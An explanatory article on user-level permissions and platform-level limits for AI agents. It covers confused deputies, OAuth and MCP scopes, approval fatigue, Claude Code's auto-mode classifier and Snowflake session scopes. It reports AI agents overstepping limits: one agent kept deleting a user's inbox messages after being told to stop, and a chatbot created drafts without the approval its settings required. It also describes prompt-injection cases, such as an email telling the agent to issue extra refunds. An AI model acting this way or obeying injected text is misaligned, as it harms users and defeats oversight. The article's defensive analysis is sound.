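# Platform-level limits and user-level permissions for AI agents

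## Who can limit what an agent does

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through tools to achieve a goal. A person states the goal, often in one sentence, and the agent works out which files to open, which services to call and in what order. It needs access to those files and services, and that access nearly always belongs to the person who set the goal or to their employer.

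Two kinds of limit apply to an agent's access. A *user-level permission* is access that the user gives the agent, either by granting it directly or by lending the agent their own account, and the user can limit the agent by withholding it. A *platform-level limit* is a restriction that neither the user nor the agent can lift. It may come from an organisation, from the *agent host* (the software or operating system that runs the agent and executes its tool calls) or from the *resource platform* (the service that holds the data or performs the operation). Engineers have built both kinds of limit into computer systems for half a century, but the limits now also apply to agents. An ordinary program uses its permissions as its programmers specified in advance, while an agent decides how to use them at run time, partly based on text that strangers wrote.

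### A refund and the four parties to it

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. A customer-service worker opens the agent in her helpdesk program and types, "Refund order 4417." The order cost 60 dollars. The shop handles its orders and card payments through an outside commerce service, where the worker's account lets her look up any order, issue refunds, change delivery addresses and export the customer list.

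The model inside the agent cannot move money. All it produces is text, so the work goes through *tool calls*, structured requests that make some system outside the model read, write, send or run something. One call runs like this:

1. The host gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes.
2. The model writes a request in a fixed format: the refund tool, order 4417, 60 dollars.
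3. The host attaches a credential, meaning a password, key or token that the service accepts, and sends the request to the commerce service.
4. The service pays the refund or refuses it, and the host passes the answer back to the model, which uses it to pick the next call.

To process a single refund, an agent has to find the order, read the customer's message, check whether somebody has already refunded it, pay the money back and write a reply. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) counts the harmless-looking reads as tool calls, along with the payment, because each needs somebody's authority. The review also cites a count of 177,436 agent tools in public repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026. A growing share of these tools take actions rather than just look up information.

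If the worker issued the refund by hand, she would request it, choose the button and use her own login, and the commerce service would carry it out. When she uses an agent, she still requests the refund, but the model chooses the action and the host holds the credential. The worker, model, host and commerce service can belong to four different parties, since the shop may have bought its helpdesk program from one company, which may rent its model from another. A valid credential on the refund request therefore doesn't show the commerce service whether the worker wanted this refund, a different one or none. For Surapani and colleagues, the security question is whether the right party authorises this specific action, within the scope that party intended and in the present context.

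### Authority, permission, grant and approval

*Authentication* establishes who is making a request, and *authorization* determines whether they may have what they ask for. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) distinguishes the two in its glossary, but agents make them easier to confuse. An agent may present a valid token and still have no authority for the refund it requests. Similarly, a refund tool on the model's list lets the agent call the tool but doesn't authorize it to do so.

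*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes four authorization terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. All four concern a *principal*, which is any person, organisation or program whose authority a system tracks.

- *Authority* is the whole range of resources that a principal may access and effects that it may produce. The worker's authority at the commerce service is everything her account can do, customer list included.
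- A *permission* is one specific operation or access that a policy allows, such as issuing refunds.
- A *grant* delegates part of the user's authority to an agent under stated conditions, and the organisation's policy bounds it. "Look up and refund order 4417, today" would be a grant.
- An *approval* is an explicit confirmation, by the user or a designated reviewer, that permits one sensitive operation or widens the grant. The worker gives one when she clicks "yes" on a box that shows 60 dollars and the customer's card.

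A user can have more authority than she means to grant an agent. If a worker wants an agent to handle one order but lets it use her login, she has in effect granted it everything the login can do.

Zhou and Zhang add that a permission at one boundary does not carry over to the next. The agent may read the order, but sending the customer's message to an outside translation service would disclose customer data to another company, which requires a separate decision. They also distinguish information that may *influence* a decision from information that may *authorise* one. The agent can use the customer's message to work out which order is meant and what went wrong with the kettle, but the message cannot authorise a larger refund, however firmly it is worded.

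Timing makes this harder. The user usually grants authority before anyone knows the plan, because the agent plans as it goes. It may find that the order is already half refunded, or that the card has expired and store credit is the only way to pay. Some effects also arrive late. If the commerce service pays the refund but its confirmation gets lost, an agent that tries again may pay twice, with valid permission each time.

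### Five layers of principals

Surapani and colleagues arrange the principals in five layers, ordered by where authority comes from, to keep track of who is acting for whom. The right-hand column applies these layers to the kettle.

| Layer | Principal | In the refund |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human users and data subjects | The worker, and also the customer whose data the order contains |
| 1 | Operator or deployer, which configures the agent, sets policy and supplies credentials | The shop |
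| 2 | Orchestrator agent, which interprets the task and picks the tools | The agent in the helpdesk program |
| 3 | Sub-agents that the orchestrator starts | A helper that drafts the reply to the customer |
| 4 | Tool endpoints, which carry out the operations | The commerce service and the helpdesk inbox |

Authority should only shrink as it passes down the layers. The drafting helper doesn't need the refund permission, so the orchestrator shouldn't pass it on. Real delegation can branch and merge, which the layers don't show, so Surapani and colleagues also keep a second map that records where each piece of content came from. The tool endpoints appear on both maps. For example, the agent needs authority to read the helpdesk inbox, and anybody with an email address can use that inbox to put text in front of the agent. Authorizing a request requires checking both maps, one for what authority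 is available and the other for whether the content behind the request should be allowed to use it.

The scheme is a vocabulary for comparing systems, and its creators claim nothing more for it. It fits this subject imperfectly in two places. It puts the commerce service at the bottom, as the part that executes, but the company behind the service also makes rules that bind the shop and the worker above it. The maker of the agent host has no layer of its own unless it is also the deployer.

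### Discretionary and mandatory control

Computer security has two standard arrangements for deciding whether the worker may pass her access on to an agent. Under *discretionary access control*, a party that has access may pass it on. *Discretionary access control (DAC)*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, lists five things, one or more of which such a party can do: pass the information to others, grant its own privileges to others, change the security attributes of people and objects, choose the attributes of new objects, and change the access rules.

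NIST's companion entry, *mandatory access control (MAC)*, lists the same five items as prohibitions that a system enforces uniformly on everyone inside its boundary, under a policy from a central authority. In the standard military example, the owner of a document doesn't decide who holds a top-secret clearance and can't relabel the document from top secret to secret. Course notes from Rutgers University trace the approach to the early 1970s, when the US Department of Defense wanted one computer to serve users with different clearances but could not accept a system in which anyone able to read a Top Secret file could also make it readable by everyone.

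User-level permissions are discretionary in this sense, because the worker has access and lends some of it to the agent. The match is not exact, because Saltzer and Schroeder define discretionary controls as ones that the creator of an object may change, and the worker neither created order 4417 nor owns it. Her employer lent her the access and decides whether she may lend it further. Many disputes about agents begin with a user who assumed that this decision was theirs.

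Platform-level limits resemble mandatory control on the point that matters most here, which is that the user can't lift them. They fall short of the full definition elsewhere. Mandatory control presupposes one authority and one policy for the whole system, whereas the refund crosses machines belonging to several companies, each of which enforces its own rules on its own equipment. The mandatory definition also reaches beyond the moment of access, since someone who may read a record still may not pass it to a person without clearance. A cap on the size of refunds does nothing of the kind. (Exceptions don't spoil the comparison. NIST's definition lets an organisation name trusted subjects whom some or all of the constraints do not bind, much as an administrator may exempt one team from a company rule.)

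A practical way to tell a user-level permission from a platform-level limit is to check who can change the setting, regardless of who wrote it. Suppose the helpdesk program comes with "ask before every refund" switched on. If the worker can switch it off, the setting is a user-level permission with a cautious default. If only the shop's administrator can, it is a platform-level limit.

### The organisation, the host and the resource platform

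Three parties can set platform-level limits on the refund. The shop, as the organisation, decides what its staff may do and what agents may do on their behalf. The helpdesk program, as agent host, executes the tool calls, so its maker can build it to withhold a tool, refuse to send a request, or keep the agent away from the rest of the worker's computer. The commerce service, as resource platform, makes the final decision on requests involving its own data, and can refuse one that the shop and the helpdesk program both allowed. Each party can only narrow what the worker's own permissions allow. One company may fill two of these roles, as when a shop runs its own order database.

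The parties that can limit an AI agent have different information. Surapani and colleagues compare six places to put a check, from right beside the model to inside the service, and find the same trade-off throughout. A check close to the model can use the task, the conversation and the plan, but a call that takes another route may bypass it. A check close to the resource is hard to bypass, but it often has little more than the name of the credential holder. The operating system can stop a command that wipes a disk, but it cannot determine whether the user wanted an email sent.

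This list leaves out the agent's written instructions because they don't guarantee that the model will comply. The shop could tell the model in plain English that refunds above 100 dollars need a manager, and a well-trained model would mostly comply. Surapani and colleagues accept that such training makes models propose unauthorised actions less often. But the compliance is probabilistic, nobody can verify it against every hostile input, and it leaves no record of a decision. They therefore want a *policy enforcement point*, a component outside the model that takes the model's output as input and decides whether to let a request through or stop it.

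### Least privilege and complete mediation

Both kinds of limit rest on principles that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975. *Least privilege* means that every program and every user should have only the privileges that the job requires. The main benefit is that an accident or error does less damage. A less often mentioned benefit is that investigators have fewer programs to examine when somebody misuses a privilege.

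For the refund, least privilege clearly rules out access to the customer list. Other permissions are harder to decide because an agent can reach the same goal by different routes that need different permissions, and much of its usefulness comes from being free to choose among them. Developers are therefore tempted to grant every permission at the start. Surapani and colleagues would apply least privilege at several levels at once: which tools the model can find, whether the current step needs the tool it picked, which order and amount go into the call, how much of the customer's record the model gets back, and what a sub-agent inherits.

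*Complete mediation* means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder draw two consequences from it. First, the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, which is unclear when four parties are involved in one refund. Second, designers should distrust any shortcut that remembers the result of an earlier check. If the shop withdraws the worker's refund rights at noon, an approval that the host stored at eleven is no longer valid. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that breaks one deserves a careful second look.

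### The confused deputy and prompt injection

A program can pass every check and still do harm if it uses its authority for the wrong party. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the classic example, which Hardy calls a nearly true story, from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of Tymshare's compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write to any file there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One day a user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

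The compiler had permission to write to the billing file, but the user did not. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler running with "authority stemming from two sources", the user who started it and the licence, with no way to indicate which one applied to a given write. This made it a *confused deputy*, a program tricked into using its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. Making the compiler refuse the billing file by name would leave other sensitive files exposed, and making it refuse the whole directory would break legitimate uses. Tymshare added a command that let a program declare which authority it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities.

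Hardy wanted to use *capabilities*. A capability is an unforgeable ticket that both names one object and authorises access to it. The user would give the compiler a ticket for the output file, and since this user could have no ticket for the billing file, they could not direct the compiler's output there.

An agent is a deputy of this kind, but its input is less restricted. The compiler took a file name from its user through a slot meant for file names, whereas the agent reads any text it receives, with the worker's request, the shop's instructions and the customer's email all in one context. *Prompt injection* is text in material the agent reads that the agent wrongly follows as an instruction. Suppose the email about the kettle ends with a line telling the assistant to refund the customer's last five orders as well. If the agent does so, the commerce service receives five well-formed requests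 with a valid credential. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a way round authorization, in which content from layer 4 is acted on with the authority of a person in layer 0. The worker never gave the email's sender any authority, and the commerce service cannot detect that the email was involved.

Hardy's remedy partly works for agents. An agent whose only ticket is for refunding order 4417 cannot refund five others, whatever the email contains, but a ticket for "the refund system" would allow all of them. Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework in the literature they reviewed that applies the capability discipline from end to end. Turning a request like "sort out this customer's complaint" into a set of narrow tickets also remains an open problem.

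### OAuth and MCP

Agents often reach outside services through OAuth, the usual way to give a program some of a person's access without giving it the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) defines it as a way for a third-party application to obtain limited access to a web service on behalf of a resource owner, who approves this in an exchange with the service. The application then holds an *access token*, whose *scope* lists the operations it allows. Scopes tend to be coarse. One that allows refunds would typically not specify the order number, the amount or the reason, so the token allows much more than the user meant to approve. OAuth also lets an application obtain access on its own behalf, in which case there may be no user behind the token.

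The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard that agents use to find and call tools. A *server* offers tools, such as "look up order" and "issue refund". The host runs one *client* for each server it connects to, and the client carries the messages. MCP's architecture description makes the host responsible for enforcing security policies and consent requirements and for handling the user's authorization decisions. Servers are supposed to receive only the context they need, while the full conversation stays with the host.

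A buyer can learn little about who checks what from a tool's support for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), because the protocol's draft authorization rules make authorization optional. A web server that requires authorization accepts OAuth tokens, and the client acts as an OAuth application. A server that runs on the user's own machine and communicates directly with the host should skip this procedure and get its credentials from its environment. The protocol's July 2026 revision also clarifies how a client asks for more access in the middle of a task. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, the client should keep the scopes it requested earlier when it asks for new ones. This is convenient for long tasks, but it lets the agent's access grow as the work goes on. An agent that began by looking up one order may finish with considerably more access than the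 worker intended when she made the request.

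## Permissions granted by the user

A user can give an agent access by letting it use an account she is logged in to, by accepting a consent screen that connects it to a service, or by approving its actions one at a time. Many products combine these methods. The methods differ in how much access the agent gets and how easily the user can revoke it.

### Lending a logged-in account

The customer-service worker from the kettle example might let an agent work in a browser where she has already signed in to the commerce service. She sees no list of permissions. The agent can do everything her account can do, because the service treats the agent's clicks as hers. The access lasts as long as the service keeps the session open, which can be minutes or months. She can end it by signing out or, on many services, by changing her password.

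Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They granted each agent a permission where possible, gave it a task that needed that permission, changed the setting, then revoked the permission and tried again. ChatGPT's agent mode, in which the model operates a browser on a remote machine, had no permission settings. It opened Gmail without approval, although ChatGPT's chat mode required explicit approval for such actions.

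Pasting an access token into an agent's settings is a less visible way of lending it an account. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a programmer who uses an older type of token to connect a coding assistant to GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. The assistant can then use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the programmer can open. It needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository.

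Permissions beyond what a task needs give an injected instruction more to exploit. Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported attack in which text in a public repository steered an agent into reading its user's private repositories and publishing them. A token that allowed only reading, and only in that one repository, would have prevented this. But the programmer's next task may be to fix a failing build, which needs write access, so programmers are constantly tempted to hand over the broad token on the first day. Users also can't count on the agent to avoid using permissions it doesn't need. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 models in which six chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases.

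### Accepting a consent screen

A consent screen is a page where the resource platform names the product requesting access and lists the access requested. If the user accepts, the agent host receives an OAuth token with limited scopes. The host can usually renew the token, so the connection lasts until the user removes it from the service's list of connected apps. The worker could connect the agent to her mailbox this way without connecting it to the commerce service.

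Before agents had consent screens, Android showed a list of permissions when somebody installed an app. Felt and colleagues studied how people handled these lists in 2012, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the Android research as reporting limited attention and comprehension. Smartphone makers have since largely switched to asking when an app needs access, according to *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025). That suits phones, where an app needs only a few things, such as the user's location. It suits agents less well, because asking at every access means asking constantly. Users also can't settle every permission in advance, since nobody knows at connection time what an agent will need.

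Revoking a permission can be harder than granting it. Michael and Roesner found that once a user had let Claude Cowork, a desktop agent from the AI company Anthropic, read or delete files in a folder, she could not revoke that access within the app. A new session started without the permission, but the old session stayed in the app's history and still had it when reopened. As far as they could determine, the user could permanently remove the access only through the operating system's controls, if it had any, or by uninstalling the app.

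Overlapping grants cause a similar problem. In *AC4A* (2026), a research system for controlling agents' access, a user who grants access to October's calendar entries and later to the whole calendar creates two separate permissions, so removing one may still leave October accessible through the other. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state between tasks, adds that an agent can keep a permission long after the user's consent has lapsed, and usually nothing detects this. An agent that starts afresh for each task avoids this because its permissions reset. Researchers have paid the problem little attention. Of the 21 proposed permission systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

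### Approving one action at a time

An approval prompt pauses the agent and shows the user one proposed action, such as "Refund 60 dollars on order 4417?" Approval covers only that call and ends when the call has run. The user then has no permission left to withdraw, and reversing the refund takes another transaction. Many products put an "always allow" or "don't ask again" option beside the yes button, which turns a single approval into a standing permission.

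A prompt protects the user only if the host enforces it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. This instruction was only text for the model to follow, and the agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

Even when a prompt is enforced, the user has the hard job of judging what the action will do and whether it belongs to the task she set. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners about this in the summer of 2026 and then surveyed 115. Practitioners were fairly comfortable with bounded, low-risk access but were stricter about sensitive data, privileged access, destructive actions and anything outside the task. How closely they looked depended on their trust in the agent, time pressure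 and the stakes. Salerno and colleagues also point out that a refusal is ambiguous, because a user who rejects a command may object to that command or to the agent's whole approach.

### What a 93% approval rate shows

The best-known figure on how often users approve an agent's requests comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Its default settings asked for approval of every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* is the primary source for the claim that users accept 93% of these prompts, but it doesn't give a sample, period or method. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the rate at 97%.

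Suppose a user approves 93% of permission prompts and can't tell harmful ones from harmless ones. The user then approves harmful prompts 93% of the time too. If the agent proposes two harmful actions, the user stops both about once in 200 times (0.07 × 0.07 = 0.0049).

But the approval rate can't show whether she is that user. Two users might each see the same 1,000 prompts, ten of them harmful, and approve 930.

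| | Harmless, approved | Harmless, refused | Harmful, approved | Harmful, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful user | 930 | 60 | 0 | 10 |
| Indiscriminate user | 921 | 69 | 9 | 1 |

The careful user stops every harmful action but also refuses 60 harmless ones, perhaps because they were irrelevant or she wanted the work done differently. The indiscriminate user stops one harmful action in ten. Both have an approval rate of 93%, because harmful prompts are so rare that how a user handles them barely changes the rate. Most prompts from a coding agent are probably harmless, so good supervision would also produce a high approval rate.

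Telling the two users apart requires planting harmful prompts and counting how many they approve. Anthropic did this in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers in a test environment. Partway through each session, the research vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline fits *approval fatigue*, in which people stop checking closely what they approve.

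This is much better evidence of inattention than the 93% figure, but the testers had no code of their own at risk and may have cared less than a programmer at work. Anthropic was also comparing them with a product it wanted to make the default. Even so, if programmers are generally careful reviewers, the testers would have to have been extremely unrepresentative to produce the 13.6% figure.

Two more of Anthropic's figures suggest that constant small requests are a large part of the problem. Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan also gives people more to disagree with, so attention doesn't explain all of that difference. Many users have also turned the requests off. As of June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

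### Predicting the user's answer

If people tire of answering permission questions, software might learn their answers. Wu and colleagues tested this for data sharing, such as whether a travel-booking tool may have the user's passport number. They asked 205 people in the US to each train an imaginary assistant. For each piece of data, participants could choose always share, share once, refuse once or always refuse. A quarter of the permission questions included data that the task did not need.

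None of the participants gave appropriate permissions for every item, and oversharing was much more common than withholding. When participants wrongly believed that the assistant needed the data it asked for, they shared it about 78% of the time. But each participant's choices were fairly consistent within a subject area and often resembled other people's, so a model could use these patterns to help predict permissions.

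The model combines two methods. *Collaborative filtering*, the technique behind film recommendations, finds people whose past choices resemble the user's and assumes she will keep choosing as they do. The second method gives a language model the user's earlier decisions, age range, education and attitudes to privacy, and prompts it for a prediction and a confidence score. In the combined version, the language model also receives the filter's most confident predictions as examples.

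The model matched the user's own choice 85.1% of the time. More worryingly, it would have shared 15.2% of the items the user wanted to withhold (the false-grant rate). Wu and colleagues could raise accuracy to 94.4% by accepting only confident predictions, but these covered just 25.9% of the requests, so the user would still have to answer the rest.

These results look less impressive beside a simple baseline. Of the 7,563 decisions in the test data, 5,244 were grants, so a program that granted every request would have been right 69% of the time. With no history for a user, the model was right 66.9% of the time, though unlike the baseline it refused some requests. Adding the user's decisions from one to four earlier queries raised accuracy to 77.7%.

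The test was also easier than real use would be. Wu and colleagues scored the model only on the "always" and "never" answers, which made up less than half of all answers, and left out the cases where participants wanted to be asked again. A model that predicts a user's choices well will also reproduce her oversharing. Even when the model correctly guesses that she would have said yes, she has not given approval as Zhou and Zhang define it.

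### Persistent rules and a permission assistant

A user can also decide permissions in advance by writing rules. In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built a test bed for comparing ways of combining rules, software and the user's judgement. As Zhou and Zhang describe it, Janus applies the user's persistent rules first. Any call that the rules don't approve goes to a *permission assistant*, which can decide or consult the user. Brigham and colleagues built six such assistants and tested them in three scenarios.

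In tests with simulated users, user input could significantly strengthen privacy and security, help from a model could reduce the effort involved, and no single design worked best everywhere. These results help compare the designs but are little evidence of what real people would click.

A rule based on a single decision may not suit later cases. Yan notes that Janus can generalise from one choice, and that its simulated tests showed this problem. Suppose the worker approves the 60-dollar refund and accepts an offer to allow all refunds under 100 dollars. If the customer's email then tricks the agent into refunding five more orders of 60 dollars each, the rule allows all five.

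Yan tested rules on 113 people without software backgrounds, who each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, and a second left the approvals to a model. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

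The rules gave the weakest protection. People who wrote them blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), and 14.5 points less than the model did. This seems to be because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. People had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group. Yan cautions that the three designs differed in several ways at once, so the study can't isolate which feature made the difference.

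The study also suggests that people can supervise much better than Anthropic's testers did. Its 140 rules, at four per person, imply 35 participants, who together faced 245 unwanted actions and let through about 60%. Those asked to approve every action must then have blocked roughly 60%, whereas 13.6% of the testers blocked their planted command. Longer sessions can't explain the gap, because the testers refused only about 17% even early on. But part of it could be explained by either of two other differences: Yan's participants judged everyday actions instead of commands, and seven of their 18 actions were unwanted, whereas each tester faced a single planted command.

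Rules about consequences also require a way to recognise them. Yan assigned the study's actions to categories by hand. A working version used a language model to label tools from their descriptions. On a deliberately difficult set of 100 tools it had not seen before, it identified the main action 90% of the time and the full set of actions 69% of the time.

### Letting a model approve

Anthropic replaced many of Claude Code's prompts with a second model. In *auto mode*, actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, run without a check. So do edits inside the project folder, because the programmer can review them through version control. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a *classifier*, a model that decides whether to block them. (A sandbox, which confines the program so that fewer actions need a question, also cuts the number of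 prompts.)

The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking, while the second reasons at more length about whatever the first flagged. Both receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. This prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision and keeps hostile text on a web page out of the classifier's input. After a block, the agent looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system involves the human again.

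Anthropic measured both kinds of error before the change of default.

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by staff | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions beyond what the user wanted | Harmful action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Harmful action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the needless blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure matters most for ordinary use, but it is rough because it represents only about nine actions out of 52. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes) hasn't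 given the agent permission to overwrite the shared history of the code.

Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands (89%), while the testers blocked only 143. The classifier stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, the testers stopped six that the classifier had allowed, and 110 got past both. These commands were clearly dangerous in themselves, which makes them easier for a classifier to catch than actions that are dangerous only because of what the user meant.

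Anthropic's other comparisons are harder to interpret. Its safety systems flagged some sessions in May and June 2026, and 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But a model graded the sessions, and users chose their own mode, so the gap may partly reflect who uses which mode and for what.

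In another test, the evaluation company Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt-injection attempts against Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But even without permission checks, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, so there were almost none for auto mode to prevent.

On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. Unless an administrator has fixed the setting, users can still switch it off, so it remains a user-level permission. Anthropic continues to recommend that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. On the evidence so far, auto mode is a clear improvement for people who were approving permission prompts without reading them, though Anthropic concedes that it is arguably a step backwards for people who were reading them.

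### What the user knows and others don't

The user is still needed because some decisions depend on facts that only she has. Brigham and colleagues give the example of an email from somebody who wants the details of a family reunion. The agent can't tell from the message whether the sender is a cousin or a stranger, but the user may know at once. The misses in auto mode also often depended on something only the user knew, namely what she had meant, and she could have answered that in a word.

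Users also want different things. Michael and Roesner consider a rule, fixed by the product's maker, that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. This rule fails both travellers who book through a small specialist agency and those who never want to share a passport. Such splits are common in the data Wu and colleagues collected. For account credentials, the standard deviation of participants' yes-or-no choices was 0.498, close to the 0.5 of an even split, so any single rule would have gone against the wishes of nearly half of them.

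Autonomy is another reason to let the user decide. If the agent sends the passport to the wrong company, the traveller has to deal with the consequences, so she may reasonably prefer her own judgement to a vendor's, even when the vendor's is better on average. She may also distrust the vendor. Only one of the 21 research proposals that Michael and Roesner reviewed treated the company that provides the agent as a possible threat to the user.

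Their own tests gave some reason for distrust. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though that action was set to "Needs approval", and the browser's log recorded that no approval was required. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic. Users could prevent it only by blocking the tool entirely.

This case for user control is strongest when the user is acting with her own data and money. The customer-service worker knows best what the customer with the cracked kettle asked for, but the 60 dollars belong to the shop and the address on the order belongs to the customer. If the worker is tired and approves the wrong refund, someone else bears most of the cost.

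## Limits set above the user's permissions

The worker who refunds the cracked kettle can also export the shop's customer list, and so can any agent that works through her account. The shop could remove that permission, but she may need it for other work. It would do better to limit only the agent and leave her access unchanged.

### Two ways to give an agent too much

An agent can end up with too much access if it inherits all of its user's permissions, as it does by default on Snowflake, a cloud service where companies store and query data. According to Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope for agents*, the inherited access can include writing to production databases and using the most powerful administrator role. Snowflake argues that role-based access control works better for people, whose habits are fairly stable, than for agents.

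The opposite error comes from shared agents. A company sets up one agent for a whole department and gives it a *service account*, which belongs to a program instead of a person. Because the agent has to serve everyone, the account often has more access than any one employee. The Hacker News, a security news site, published an example contributed by Wing Security. A new employee with deliberately limited access asks the marketing department's agent why customers are leaving, and the agent replies with detailed records that he couldn't have opened himself. The agent is acting as a confused deputy, using its own access for someone who lacks it. The logs show only the agent's account. Wing sells software for detecting this problem and the example is not a documented incident, but it doesn't require an unusual setup.

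Fixing one error can cause the other. If the shop moves its agent from the worker's login to a service account, the agent no longer inherits her access, but a trainee who can't issue refunds may be able to get the agent to issue one.

### The intersection rule

Both errors have the same remedy, which is to check the user's permissions and the agent's permissions together, along with any ceiling the organisation has set:

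effective permissions = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ ceiling

The symbol ∩ means intersection, so the agent may do only what appears in all three sets. The user's set stops a shared agent from giving people access they lack. The agent's set stops the agent from inheriting all of the user's permissions. The ceiling applies the organisation's limits to all agents, regardless of the user.

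| Operation | User | Agent | Ceiling | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read orders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Issue refunds | Any amount | Any amount | Up to 100 dollars | Up to 100 dollars |
| Export customers | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Read staff files | Yes | No | No | No |
| Send email | No | Yes | To the customer only | No |

The agent can read orders and refund up to 100 dollars. It can't send email because the worker has no permission to send it, even though the agent has that permission and the ceiling allows it. Raising the ceiling wouldn't help, because a ceiling never grants permissions. The agent can still draft a reply, but someone with permission to send email has to send it.

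*Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) defines the rule for combining policies that contain numbers and explicit bans. The combination of two policies allows only the operations that both allow, bans everything that either one bans, and applies the tighter of any two numerical limits. The refund limit is therefore the smallest of the three, 100 dollars. Under this rule, a combination never allows more than any of its parts, and the order in which an administrator adds the policies doesn't affect the result.

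This proof does not show that the ceiling is sensible, or that one exists. In Rajagopalan and Rao's system, a missing policy adds no constraints, and a missing ceiling in Snowflake has the same effect. An administrator who forgets to set one leaves the agent with all of the user's access.

### Restricted Session Scopes in Snowflake

Snowflake calls its ceiling a *Restricted Session Scope*. The version that administrators control became generally available on September 3, 2026, according to the release note *Sep 3, 2026* (Snowflake, 2026), and the version that users control followed on September 14. Snowflake is the resource platform here, so it can check requests right beside the data. It normally gives privileges to roles and roles to people, and the scope adds a second check:

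1. An administrator lists the kinds of operation that agents may perform and the databases where they may perform them. Snowflake refuses anything that is not on the list. The administrator can also name roles that an agent may not switch to.
2. The administrator puts the scope in a *session policy*, a set of rules for logged-in sessions, and attaches the policy to the company's whole account or to one user.
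3. When an agent is active in a session, Snowflake checks each action against both the user's roles and the scope. Both must allow it.
4. The user can add a scope of her own to a single chat with CoCo, one of Snowflake's agents. This can only narrow the access further.

The account-wide and per-user scopes are platform-level limits, because only an administrator can change them. The chat-level scope is a user-level permission. The user can't loosen it during the chat, but she can start a new chat without it.

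Kawabata (2026), in *[New Feature] Snowflake's Restricted Session Scope is Now Generally Available*, tested a scope that allowed reading everywhere but writing only in a *sandbox* database set aside for experiments. He ran the same commands through CoCo and by hand, as the same user with the same role. Without the scope, CoCo could write to the production database. With the scope, the results were as follows:

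| Operation | By hand | Through the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Read production orders | Allowed | Allowed |
| Add a row to production orders | Allowed | Refused |
| Create a table in production | Allowed | Refused |
| Add a row in the sandbox | Allowed | Allowed |
| Create a table in the sandbox | Allowed | Refused |

Kawabata then prohibited role switching and told CoCo to switch to an administrator role. He clicked "Allow" on every approval prompt, and Snowflake still refused every switch. The main advantage of a ceiling over an approval prompt is that a user who has stopped reading the prompts can't override the ceiling by approving them all. The mechanism worked as described, though the test covered only one account and one of Snowflake's own agents.

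However, the levels don't all combine by intersection. In Snowflake, a policy attached to one user replaces the account-wide policy for that user. Session policies also hold other settings, such as timeouts. By these rules, an administrator who gives one user a new policy just to change her timeout would also remove the account-wide ceiling from her agents. Kawabata did not test this case because he was working on a shared account.

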